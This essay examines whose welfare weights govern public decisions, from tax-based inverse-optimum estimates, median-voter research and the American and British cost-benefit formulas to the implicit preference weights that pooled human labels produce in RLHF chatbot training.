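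Lockwood and Weinzierl argue that at least one of three common beliefs must be wrong: that tax policy broadly reflects what the public wants, that taxes discourage work only about as much as economists estimate, and that the public gives little weight to an extra dollar for the rich. A larger elasticity, meaning that taxes discourage work more, would partly explain the results, but even at an elasticity of 0.6, the top 1% had a weight above 0.4 in 2010. Most Americans tell pollsters that high earners should pay more tax, which suggests that policy doesn't reflect what they want. But in their own survey, Lockwood and Weinzierl found that such answers may depend on what information people receive first.

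*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) used all US income tax returns from 2012 to estimate weights that fell from about 1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution to 0.65 at the top. Hendren also uses the weights to measure what it costs the government to make people at each income $1 better off. By changing the tax schedule, the government could take $1 from the poor and give the rich about $1.77 (1.15/0.65), whether or not any politician thinks a poor person's dollar matters 1.77 times as much.

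We therefore can't conclude from these results that American politicians care more about the rich than Dutch or Swedish ones do. LeGrand, Ragot and Rodrigues point out in their comparison of France and the United States that a difference in political systems can produce the same policies as a difference in social preferences.

### The median voter, the average voter and a fair sum

The tax studies help us estimate how far policy is from a fair weighted sum of welfare, if we also have a view about how much welfare an extra pound or euro brings. Political scientists more often ask whether officials do what the median voter wants. They could also compare officials with the average voter, and these comparisons can give different answers.

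In the earlier example of a parks budget, a mayor who spends £30,000 does what the median voter wants but spends £20,000 less than the average amount voters want. How far she is from a fair budget depends on how much each resident loses when the budget differs from the one they want. The fair budget could be well above £50,000 if the two residents who want large budgets have no gardens and the others would barely notice the cost, but it could be below £50,000 if those two just like flower beds.

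### Officials' own preferences

If the median voter decided policy, it wouldn't matter who held office. India provided a good test of this when it began to reserve a third of village council head posts for women, in randomly chosen villages. In *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo studied 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. To find out what villagers wanted, they looked at the requests men and women had made to their councils.

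In both West Bengal and Rajasthan, women asked about drinking water more often than men did. In West Bengal, councils reserved for women built or repaired about 24 drinking-water facilities, compared with about 15 in other councils. Women there also asked about roads more often than men did, and the councils they led invested more in roads. In Rajasthan, where men cared more about roads, councils led by women invested less in them.

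Voters in reserved and unreserved villages were alike on average, so at least one group of councils must have departed from what the median voter wanted. Chattopadhyay and Duflo didn't measure which group was closer to a fair weighting. People's requests show what they want, but not how much they would gain from it.

David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, studied members of the US House of Representatives who had won narrowly between 1946 and 1995. Districts that narrowly elect a Democrat should be similar to those that narrowly elect a Republican. But when a liberal campaign group scored the winners' voting records from 0 to 100, the Democrats scored about 48 points higher than the Republicans. So wherever the median voter in these districts falls on this scale, the two parties' winners must be at least 24 points away on average.

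They also tested whether competition makes candidates more moderate. After a narrow Democratic win, the district's next representative scored about 21 points higher than after a narrow Republican win. A narrow win made the party 48 percentage points more likely to win the next election. Given the 48-point gap between the parties' scores, this alone would produce a difference of about 0.48 × 48 = 23 points, so there is no sign that candidates moved towards their opponents when their chances got worse. Voters seem to have chosen between two fixed positions, as they do in models where winners carry out their own favourite policies.

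Devin Caughey and Jasjeet Sekhon objected in 2011 that narrow winners and losers in House elections already differed before the vote, for example in how much money they had. This weakens the claim that the districts were alike. But those differences could hardly explain a gap of 48 points, and the conclusion about the median voter doesn't depend on the districts being identical.

Officials may also be wrong about what voters want. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 American state politicians how many of their constituents supported various policies, and compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors. Broockman and Skovron suggest that this may be because Republican voters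 contact politicians more often. A politician who only wanted to please the median voter could therefore choose the wrong policy. However, the study did not measure how far politicians' decisions are from what the median voter wants.

For *Preferences for redistribution policies among politicians and citizens*, Olivera, Breunig and colleagues (2025) interviewed sitting members of seven parliaments and surveyed representative samples of citizens. In both groups, support for redistribution was most closely related to ideology and beliefs about fairness. Citizens' support also depended on mistaken beliefs about how concentrated wealth is, but such beliefs mattered much less for politicians. Correcting politicians' errors about wealth would therefore probably do little to change the weights they prefer.

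Parties may not respond much to changes in inequality either. AlphaGalileo's *Political parties ignore existing economic inequality* describes a 2025 study in which Alexander Horn and colleagues had online workers classify 850,000 statements from election manifestos in 12 OECD countries from 1970 to 2020. The results cast doubt on earlier research suggesting that left-wing parties react more strongly to income inequality. If earnings become more unequal and parties' plans stay the same, policy can move further from a fair weighting without any change in the parties' values.

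### Does policy follow the rich?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, presents the best-known evidence that policy favours the rich. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about a proposed policy change, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then estimated how much adoption depended on the views of people at the median and 90th percentile of income, and on the positions of interest groups.

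Taken alone, the views of people at the median income predicted policy well. When Gilens and Page also included the views of people at the 90th income percentile and the positions of interest groups, the estimated effect of median-income views fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for views at the 90th percentile. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. When these citizens get what they want, it is usually because richer people or interest groups want it too.

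Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Omar Bashir, 2015) argued that because the two groups' opinions are so similar, the method could find that average citizens had almost no influence even if they had considerable influence.

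Gilens responds to the point about majorities that counting them treats a disagreement of 51% to 49% like one of 90% to 10%. When he looked only at questions where the groups' levels of support differed by at least ten percentage points, policy followed the rich and hardly responded to the middle.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gilens and Page ask whose opinions cause policy to change, while Branham and colleagues ask how often each group gets the result it wants. A group with no influence can still do well if it agrees with people who have influence. Results matter more than influence for judging how well policy serves people, and they are less unequal than the influence estimates of 0.03 and 0.76. But a group that relies on this agreement has no protection on issues where influential people disagree with it.

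This research comes closest to measuring the gap between policy and the median voter, although someone with a median income isn't always the median voter on an issue. It can't measure the gap between policy and a fair sum, because it gives every policy question equal weight. A tax reform worth thousands of dollars a year to millions of people affects the results as much as a minor change in foreign policy.

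Money in politics may explain only part of the American findings. *Unequal Policy Responsiveness in the Netherlands* examines the same question in a country where Jacobs and colleagues consider party financing unimportant by international standards. Unequal responsiveness there would not contradict the party study, in which the rich had almost no weight, because that study covers only taxes and benefits related to earnings. It leaves out capital income, wealth and everything else that a government does.

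Voters may also contribute to the gap between policy and what they consider fair. In *Revealed Preference for Redistribution and the Role of Government*, Rodemeier and Sun ran experiments in which Americans made real decisions about transfers between poor and rich people. Participants across the political spectrum showed strong concern for the poor. Combined with estimates of how people respond to taxes, their choices implied tax rates far more progressive than any on the political agenda.

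Yet Americans vote for less progressive policies than their choices imply. Rodemeier and Sun trace this to a dislike of government redistribution. An official who follows people's votes would therefore choose lower taxes on the rich than one who uses the weights implied by the same people's transfers.

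## Should public decisions use officials' own weights or an independent standard?

When people's votes imply one set of weights and their other choices imply another, an official who wants to follow their wishes has to pick one. She could instead decide for herself what is best for her constituents. Political theorists call an official who follows her constituents' instructions a delegate, and one who follows her own judgement a trustee.

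Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the representative as trustee in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament. He told them that a representative owes them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He also described Parliament as the assembly of one nation with one interest, rather than a meeting of ambassadors from rival places. Burke later supported freer trade with Ireland, which Bristol's merchants opposed, and he gave up the seat in 1780 when he faced defeat.

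Burke treated who judges and whose welfare counts as a single question. A delegate from Bristol gives people elsewhere a weight of 0 unless her voters tell her otherwise, and within Bristol she uses whatever weights the vote produces. Burke's trustee counts the whole nation and considers how well people's lives go instead of what they ask for. But the two questions are separate, since voters could instruct a delegate to help the poorest people anywhere, and a trustee could use her own judgement to serve only Bristol.

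In the town with three residents, a mayor who acts as a delegate builds the park, because Ben and Cal prefer it. A mayor who acts as a trustee could build the library instead, because Cal hardly cares and the park would flood Dora's farm in the next village. But Mayor Ann, who gave herself a weight of 0.6, could also call herself a trustee. A trustee is expected to use her judgement about people's good, but the role doesn't specify how to weigh one person's good against another's.

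The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that an official doesn't represent people if she can't act independently, because she is then only a messenger, or if she constantly does the opposite of what they want. In Pitkin's view, a representative may go against her constituents' wishes, but she then needs a good explanation in terms of their interests. An official who publishes her weights before she decides has already given part of that explanation.

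### Weights from the people in charge

Officials usually rely on analysts to estimate a project's costs and benefits in money and add them up, which is called cost-benefit analysis. Someone has to tell the analysts what weights to use. In 1968 the economist Burton Weisbrod proposed inferring the weights from the projects a government had already chosen. The inverse-optimum method applies the same idea to taxes.

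Suppose a government could build a reservoir worth £100 million to people on average incomes, or another at the same cost that is worth £60 million to them and £20 million to poor farmers. It builds the second, although the total is £20 million lower. If w is the weight on a pound for the farmers, the two reservoirs are equally good when 60 + 20w = 100, so w = 2. Weisbrod treated comparisons of this kind as equations. With enough projects, an analyst can solve them for the weights of several groups at once. (Strictly, the choice of the second reservoir shows only that the weight is at least 2.)

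Partha Dasgupta, Stephen Marglin and Amartya Sen took a different approach in their 1972 guidelines on project evaluation for UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development. They thought political leaders should set the weights for the whole country, but didn't expect leaders to name numbers when asked. So the analyst works out the weight at which the best project changes, and asks the minister to choose between the projects. For the reservoirs, this switching value is 2. If the minister picks the one that helps the farmers, her weight is at least 2. If she later faces a choice with a switching value of 3 and picks the project that is better for average earners, her weight is at most 3. After several such choices, analysts know the range well enough to use it in smaller decisions that never reach her.

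The case for both proposals rests on democratic authority. Voters chose the minister and can remove her, but they did not elect the analysts. Charles Schultze, who chaired President Carter's Council of Economic Advisers, used to tell colleagues that economists can work out what a policy does for each group, but have no special expertise in deciding whether steelworkers in Pennsylvania or dairy farmers in Wisconsin should come first.

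But Weisbrod's version makes past decisions right by definition. If the government built the second reservoir because it lay in a marginal constituency, the calculation would still give poor farmers a weight of 2, as if the government had acted out of concern for them. Analysts who used that weight would then recommend more such projects. They could show that a new decision was inconsistent with earlier ones, but not that the earlier ones were unfair.

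In 1999, the economists James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi analysed 150 toxic waste sites that the US Environmental Protection Agency was responsible for cleaning up. The agency looked at the highest risk any individual might face, including possible future residents, and its choices also followed politics and media attention. Hamilton and Viscusi found that a plain cost-benefit test, which counted everyone actually exposed, would have cost less, protected people better and particularly helped minorities, many of whom lived in crowded areas near the sites. An analyst who inferred weights from the agency's past choices would have carried its neglect of those areas into later decisions.

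This objection applies less to the UNIDO procedure, because the minister knows she is choosing a weight and that analysts will hold her to it. The procedure still can't show that 2 is a fairer weight than 1 or 5. It also assumes one decision-maker with stable views, but ministers change.

### The American formula

The United States tried a published formula instead. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which belongs to the president's executive office, instructs federal agencies on cost-benefit analysis through two documents. Circular A-4 covers regulations and Circular A-94 covers spending programmes. In November 2023 OMB issued new versions of both, and as OMB (2023) announced, the new Circular A-4 replaced one from September 2003. The new versions gave agencies the option of multiplying each income group's gains and losses by

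w = (group's median income ÷ national median income)^−1.4.

The exponent is an elasticity. When someone's income rises by 1%, the value to them of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4%, compared with 1% under the logarithm. The formula otherwise relies on Robbins's working assumption and gives everyone an importance of 1, so the weight only converts dollars into welfare.

The table applies the formula with a national median income of $75,000. The last column shows how large a group's benefits must be to justify each dollar of cost to median-income households.

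| Household income | Weight | Benefit needed per $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.7 | $0.21 |
| $50,000 | 1.8 | $0.57 |
| $75,000 | 1 | $1.00 |
| $100,000 | 0.67 | $1.50 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 | $3.95 |
| $400,000 | 0.096 | $10.42 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.027 | $37.58 |

OMB didn't apply the weights to the most important benefit in American regulation, a lower risk of death. Agencies value each death they expect to prevent at about $12 million, whoever is at risk. With the weights, this would have become about $56 million for people in households with incomes of $25,000 and $320,000 for people in households with incomes of $1 million. OMB argued that the single figure already reflects the weights. Richer people would pay more to reduce their risk, and if the amount rises by 1.4% for each 1% increase in income, the higher payment exactly cancels the lower weight.

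Most estimates from American wages put that increase at between 0.5% and 1%, so the two don't cancel. At 0.6%, the weighted value of preventing a death would be about $29 million at an income of $25,000 and about $3 million at $400,000. OMB could have avoided the problem by openly making the moral claim that everyone's life counts equally, whatever people would pay, but it had presented its weights as an estimate.

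### One administration's weights?

Viscusi, who reviewed the draft circular for OMB, became a prominent critic of the formula. He argued that the weights reflected the views of President Biden's OMB rather than those of American society, and he predicted that a Republican or centrist Democratic administration would drop them. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and two recent editors of its journal sent OMB a letter opposing the weights.

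Viscusi pointed out that the weights didn't match the administration's other policies. Biden had promised not to raise taxes on households with incomes below $400,000. If a dollar is worth less than a tenth as much to a household near that limit as to one with the median income, it is hard to see why the richer household should be protected from a tax rise. The administration also wanted 40% of the benefits of certain programmes to go to disadvantaged communities, and agencies used their own criteria to decide which communities qualified. Anyone inferring the administration's weights would therefore have got different answers from its tax pledge, its spending target and its circulars.

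He also objected that nobody outside OMB could reproduce the figure of 1.4. OMB cited six kinds of evidence but didn't show how it had combined them. One literature review had estimated 1.6, but OMB set that estimate aside because 75 of the results behind it were duplicates. The lack of explanation might have caused trouble in court, because American judges can strike down a regulation if the reasoning behind it is arbitrary. A federal appeals court once overturned an energy rule partly because OMB hadn't explained the discount rate that the rule relied on.

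Supporters of weights include the legal scholars Zachary Liscow and Cass Sunstein and, more generally, Matthew Adler, who favours the prioritarian sum. They mainly argue that an analysis without weights isn't neutral. It measures a benefit by what people would pay for it, and rich people would pay more for the same improvement in their lives because they have more money. Giving every dollar a weight of 1 is therefore as much a moral choice as giving some dollars a weight of 4.7. By Adler's standard, OMB's formula should also give extra priority to the welfare of people who are badly off, which it doesn't.

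This seems right about the analysis, but it doesn't settle who should choose the weights. Viscusi's main complaint was that Congress, not OMB, should decide how much to redistribute, because Congress passes tax and welfare laws in public, whereas OMB had put its formula in a footnote. But the circulars had an elected president behind them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* recounts that the revision of Circular A-4 began with an executive order Biden issued in 2023, which also led to new ways for the public to take part in making regulations.

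Biden's successor had the same authority to remove the weights. President Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), signed on 31 January 2025, directed OMB's director to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB dates its memorandum carrying this out to 12 February. On 8 April the director, Vought, revoked Circular A-94 and reinstated its October 1992 version in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

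Those older circulars apply now. OMB's list of memoranda up to June 2026 includes no replacement for either, and in March 2026 OMB issued new discount rates to go with Circular A-94. In both circulars, OMB asks agencies to describe who gains and who loses, but it provides no weights. The 2023 formula for regulations lasted 15 months. A road or a power station lasts for decades, but if weights changed with every president, whether it was built would depend on when it was analyzed.

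### The British version

British governments of different parties have kept distributional weights in their guidance for much longer. The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, which the Treasury updated in February, sets out how departments must assess proposals that involve significant public spending. Its formula is

w = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3,

after an adjustment for the size and make-up of households, since £30,000 goes further for a single person than for a family of four. A pound to a group with half the median income counts as £2.46, and a pound to a group with twice the median counts as 41p.

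Analysts don't have to use the formula for everything. If a proposal has little effect on who gets what, they can describe that effect in words. If the effect is significant, they should estimate each group's gains and losses, possibly in plain money. They need to estimate welfare effects only if redistribution is one of the proposal's aims or the effects are very large. If they use weights, they must show the unweighted figures next to the weighted ones.

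Ministers then decide, and neither total binds them. The Treasury forbids officials to reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some threshold, and leaves decision-makers to weigh the money against risks, effects on different groups, and benefits that have no price. The British system therefore applies an independent standard in the analysis and leaves the decision to a minister's own judgement. This is close to what Pitkin asked for, provided that ministers explain why when they go against the figures.

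The Treasury also decides whose welfare counts. Appraisals cover everyone who lives in the United Kingdom, but not visitors or people who might move there later, although analysts may sometimes include groups such as soldiers posted abroad. Officials planning a local project should consider large effects on other parts of the country. If Dora's farm is in the next English village, the town's analysts should report the damage to it, though they have some discretion over how to treat it. If her farm is across the border in the Republic of Ireland, her loss has a weight of 0. Appraisals of foreign aid are an exception, and include the costs and benefits to people in the country receiving it. These rules about whose welfare counts are political decisions that don't follow from the diminishing value of money, and they remain political even when analysts use a formula with an exponent of 1.3.

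### Where 1.3 comes from, and whether to change it

The Treasury bases the exponent on a review of international evidence. It uses a second elasticity, of 1, to compare people who live at different times. It expects people in the future to be richer, so it counts a pound for them as less than a pound today. For this reason alone, a pound for a future person twice as rich as today's average counts as 50p, compared with 41p for someone today who is twice as rich as the median person. So the British government already weights people by income in every long-term project, even when its analysts don't use distributional weights.

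In June 2026 Freeman and Groom, two economists commissioned by the Treasury, recommended a single elasticity of 1.25 for both purposes in their *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. They compared several kinds of British evidence, along with the opinions of experts.

| Evidence | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Income tax rates | 1.5 |
| How consumption responds to interest rates | 1.6 |
| How much insurance people buy | 2.2 |
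| Reported satisfaction with life at different incomes | 1.3 |
| Survey of economists | average 1.35, median 1 |

The tax estimate assumes that the government wants every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. The elasticity is then ln(1 − m) ÷ ln(1 − a), where a is the share of income someone pays in tax and m is the share they would pay on an extra pound. For someone who pays 30% overall and 42% on the next pound, this gives 1.53. But tax rates also reflect political bargaining and the need to keep people working, as Freeman and Groom acknowledge.

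Some of this evidence comes from the people an independent standard is supposed to check. If politicians set taxes to please voters in the middle, an elasticity inferred from those taxes reflects their priorities, much as Weisbrod's weights did. Insurance and interest rates avoid this problem, but they show how people handle their own money under risk and over time, which needn't match what anyone thinks is fair between people. Life satisfaction comes closest to measuring welfare, but using it requires assuming that a 7 out of 10 means the same to everybody.

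Freeman and Groom call 1.25 a "deliberate social calibration" and don't claim it is the true number. They describe using one value for both purposes as a convention that keeps the guidance simple. They also show how much of a transfer can be lost before it stops doing good. If the government takes money from one person and gives it to another who has half as much, the transfer does some good as long as the share lost is below 50% with an elasticity of 1, 58% with 1.25, 65% with 1.5 and 75% with 2. A minister or a voter can form a view on these percentages without knowing what an elasticity is.

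Freeman and Groom's other proposals might change the results more than the move from 1.3 to 1.25. They want analysts always to present a weighted total when a project affects groups or regions very unequally, and they would like that total to become the main result. They also show that using a group's median income can understate the needs of its poorest members. In their simulation of British incomes, the Green Book's method gives the poorest fifth of people a weight of 2.7. If the members of that fifth share the benefits equally, the average of their individual weights is 4.1. Part of the difference arises because Freeman and Groom compare incomes with the national mean instead of the median. The rest arises because weights rise steeply at the lowest incomes, which the group's median doesn't reflect.

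The Treasury can accept or reject these recommendations, so its standard isn't fully independent of politics either. The review followed a complaint by the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, that the rules might be unfair to regions outside London and the south-east. Even so, a later government that wanted a different elasticity would have to dispute the published evidence, whereas critics of OMB's elasticity of 1.4 had no such evidence to examine.

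### Showing the groups without the weights

As a compromise, many of the American critics wanted analysts to report an unweighted total along with a breakdown of who gains and who loses. Viscusi suggested that OMB should require every agency to use the same income groups, so that agencies couldn't choose groupings that made their plans look good. Politicians could then favour whichever group they liked, but would have to do so openly. He added that economists could infer weights from these decisions, and that such weights would have more legitimacy than a formula. This is Weisbrod's proposal with better data, and it has the same weakness.

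The breakdown of who gains and loses is still worth having, because no weights can be applied without it. The older American circulars already ask for one, but reviews have found that agencies seldom provide much of this information. Even with a good breakdown, the unweighted total is still the only number that summarises the project, and a busy official is likely to look at it first.

Another approach is to show the total under several sets of weights. Suppose the government can afford one of two flood defences. One would save £10 million for households with twice the median income, and the other would save £3 million for households with half the median.

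| Elasticity | Richer area | Poorer area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.25 (Freeman and Groom) | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| 1.3 (Green Book) | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| 1.4 (OMB in 2023) | 3.8 | 7.9 |

The poorer area comes out ahead if the elasticity is above a switching value of about 0.87, as is every elasticity these experts have proposed. The richer area comes out ahead without weights. So the minister doesn't need to choose between 1.25 and 1.4, only to decide whether a pound matters enough more to the poorer households to put the elasticity above 0.87. If the second scheme saved only £1.7 million, the switching value would be 1.28, which is between Freeman and Groom's figure and the Green Book's, and the dispute over the exact figure would then matter.

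This is the UNIDO procedure with the expert estimates added, and it seems the best of these compromises for large decisions. It lets officials use their own judgement, but shows them and everyone else what that judgement implies. It works less well for the thousands of small decisions that no minister sees, where someone has to fix a single set of weights in advance. It can also be abused, because an official who sees all the totals before committing to a weight can pick the weight that favours the project she already wanted.

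### Leaving it to taxes

Many economists would keep weights out of cost-benefit analysis. They think governments should choose the projects with the largest unweighted totals and use taxes and benefits to help the poor. Viscusi illustrates the reason with a $25,000 house whose owner has an income of $25,000. OMB's formula values the house at $116,400, so the government could justify spending almost that much to protect it from a flood. If the government instead paid the owner $70,700 and let the flood destroy the house, the owner would be $45,700 better off than with the house, and the people paying would save the same amount.

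Redistribution through taxes also has a cost. Hendren estimates that rich Americans lose about $1.77 for each $1 that reaches the poor through taxes, and other policies can be compared with that rate. Under OMB's weights, a regulation could pass even if it cost a $400,000 household $10 for each $1 it gave a $25,000 household, although a tax rise that cost rich people $10 could give poor people about $5.65. But a regulation that costs the rich $1.50 for each $1 it gives the poor takes less from them than taxes would, and it would fail an unweighted analysis.

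The comparison with taxes is relevant only if the government would really make the payment, because a hypothetical payment doesn't help the owner of the flooded house. If a legislature does not intend to raise taxes on the rich, the choice is between the regulation and nothing, and anyone who accepts OMB's weights should prefer the regulation.

Relying on taxes also leaves the choice of weights to politicians. If Dutch parties give too little weight to the working poor, or American tax policy gives too much to the welfare of richer people, choosing public projects by unweighted totals does not correct this.

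Unweighted totals also don't help officials write tax rules. A payment from one person to another costs the first as much as it benefits the second, so it adds nothing to the total, whoever the two people are. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports a proposal by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center to exempt such rules from the analysis that OMB requires, because it offers too little useful guidance. An exemption would spare officials the calculation, but they would still have to decide how much a dollar matters to the person who pays it and to the person who receives it.

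## Whose weights are built into automated systems now?

Analysts who follow the Green Book can look up the weights they use. Companies that train chatbots also trade off what different people want, but their usual training method weights those people's preferences in a way that nobody chose.

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company pays people, called labellers, to choose the better of two answers to the same question. It pools these choices, or labels, and fits a reward model, which scores answers so that higher-scoring ones win more comparisons. Then it adjusts the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that the reward model describes a single "mythical" user, whose preferences best explain everybody's labels.

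### How labels become weights

Suppose ten people use a chatbot that can answer a question bluntly or gently. Six of them get a utility of 0.6 from the blunt answer and 0.4 from the gentle one. The other four get 0 from the blunt answer and 1 from the gentle one. If these numbers are in a common unit, the gentle answer has the higher average utility, 0.64 compared with 0.36.

In the standard model of how people label answers, a person prefers answer x to answer y with probability

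1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If β is 10, each of the six picks the blunt answer 88% of the time, and the other four almost always pick the gentle one. With equal numbers of labels from everyone, the blunt answer wins 53% of comparisons. The reward model therefore scores it higher, and a chatbot that maximises the score always gives it.

Everyone had the same number of labels, but their utilities didn't have the same weight. Each of the six had a utility difference of 0.2, which gave their favourite a lead of 76 percentage points (88 minus 12). Each of the four had a difference of 1, which gave their favourite a lead of 100 points. So a preference five times as strong had only 1.3 times as much influence, and a unit of utility counted 3.8 times as much for one of the six as for one of the four.

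The weights also depend on who the company asks and how often. If the company had hired five people of each kind, the blunt answer would have won only 44% of comparisons. If the four had each labelled twice as many pairs as the others, it would have won 38%. If everyone had been more hesitant, with a β of 2, the original ten would have chosen it 41% of the time. More hesitation makes the labels more informative about how strong people's preferences are, because people hesitate less when they care more.

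Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a model trained on pooled labels affects each person's welfare as if, for every question, it drew a labeller at random and chose as that labeller would. The result holds if the model keeps some of its labellers' randomness and faces the same mix of questions as they did. Someone who supplied 2% of the labels has a 2% chance of being drawn. In the example, the chatbot would be blunt 53% of the time and average utility would be 0.49. As the company pushes harder for a high score, the chatbot becomes blunt more often and average utility falls towards 0.36.

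### How much welfare can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, which compares the trained model with the best possible one. Computer scientists use the same measure for elections. In the example, the ratio of average utilities is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that β is the same for everyone. These assumptions fix the conversion rates between people in advance.

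If each user labels only one pair, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. Some loss is unavoidable because populations with different utilities can produce the same percentages, and no method can use the labels to distinguish between them.

When β is 10, a tiny difference in utility produces a lead of 5 per unit of difference, and the largest possible difference produces a lead of about 1 per unit. Pooling can therefore give one person's utility up to five times the weight of another's, which is also the worst-case distortion.

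Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, achieves this bound. It would still choose the blunt answer in the example, because that answer wins 53% of the time, but its loss can never exceed the bound. RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is twice as high. Companies also usually require the trained model to stay close to the original one, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. If the pairs that labellers see aren't drawn independently, β no longer limits the distortion.

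Without the requirement to stay close to the original model, RLHF ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, so an answer's score depends on which other answers it was compared with. Gölz and colleagues note that the same is true of public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank chatbots by pooling users' comparisons.

Unlike a town council, a chatbot can give different people different answers. If it were blunt with the six and gentle with the four, the average utility would be 0.76, higher than with either answer alone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a training method that achieves the bound for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

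This is a good solution for coffee and for a chatbot's tone, where one person's answer doesn't have to affect anyone else. Someone still has to draw up the list of groups, and a minority that isn't on it is protected only as part of larger groups. The method also can't resolve disagreements about a shared outcome, such as which patient receives a kidney.

### Choosing the consequences first

Wojtowicz and colleagues deal with shared outcomes by describing options by their features. Suppose a system has to send a food donation to one of two organisations. The first serves people who are one unit poorer but is one unit further away. Ann gives poverty a value of 3 and distance −1, while Ben gives them 1 and −2.

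A system that picks the first organisation 90% of the time, rather than half the time as a coin toss would, delivers 0.4 more units of help to poor people and 0.4 more units of distance. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this pair of numbers the system's impact. Ann gains 0.8 from it (0.4 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8), and Ben loses 0.4 (0.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.4). For a real system, Wojtowicz and colleagues average the impact over all the questions it will face.

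These few numbers are enough to calculate everyone's welfare, however complicated the system is. The possible impacts form a solid with flat faces, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call impact space, and some corner of it always maximises a given weighted sum of welfare. They also prove that every impact inside the solid corresponds to a single setting of the model's relevant parameters. A planner can therefore choose the consequences first and then work out which model produces them.

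They derive several protocols from this. The utilitarian protocol maximises a weighted sum, which they justify by Harsanyi's theorem. Another draws one person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and follows that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, but it can lose almost all of the achievable welfare if a few people care intensely about something and everybody else mildly prefers the opposite. Pooled training amounts to the same rule if labellers are perfectly consistent, but otherwise they can gain by exaggerating. In the chatbot example, the six could raise the blunt answer's share from 53% to 60% by always choosing it.

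A third protocol maximises the weighted sum subject to a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the floor has the same effect as changing each person's weight from w to w + η, where η is positive only if the person would otherwise have fallen below the floor. A planner can therefore guarantee everybody a minimum level of welfare without choosing the final weights, which depend on what everybody wants.

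They tested the protocols on four sets of human choices.

| Decision | Who chose | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Respondents who each made about 400 choices between patients | How much the features matter |
| Food distribution | 19 people involved with a charity, 45 choices each | How much the features matter |
| Chatbot answers | 2,387 annotators | Which features are good |
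| Trolley problems | Visitors to the Moral Machine website who judged 100 to 500 cases each | Which features are good |

Following one person at random lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare in all four cases, so the worst case did not arise. But with chatbot answers, some annotators did worse than they would have with coin tosses, whether the model came from pooled training, random draws or the utilitarian protocol. A floor removed these losses but lowered average welfare, mostly because of the protection it gave a small number of people.

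The tests use a questionable method to compare how strongly different people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's preferences from their own choices, and the estimates are larger for people who choose more consistently. Someone who labels carelessly after a long shift therefore looks like someone who doesn't care much. When people in the kidney study saw the same question again, they changed their answer 6.9% of the time, which could reflect weak preferences or tiredness.

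### Whose preferences to collect

A company with a limited budget also has to decide whose labels to pay for. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) make this decision with explicit weights in *Who Should We Listen to More?*. In their set-up, a language model predicts each person's labels from a written profile, and the company can replace some predictions with the person's own labels. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others.

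Each person's score is 1 minus the average squared error in their labels. It measures how accurately the training data represent that person's preferences, so it isn't a measure of welfare in either of the usual senses. Ding and colleagues put each score through a function that rises but gets flatter, like the ones prioritarians apply to welfare, and maximise a weighted sum of the results. Two settings control the weights, one that can double the weight of a chosen target group and one that gives priority to people with low scores. At the strength used in the main tests, a small gain for someone with a score of 0.78 counts about 1.7 times as much as the same gain for someone at 0.90.

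The table gives average scores, in percent, for a collection of artificial African profiles when the company buys 20% of the labels. The target group is a random tenth of the profiles.

| How the company picks labels to buy | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys none | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Equal weights, no priority | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
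| Double weight for the target group, priority for low scores | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
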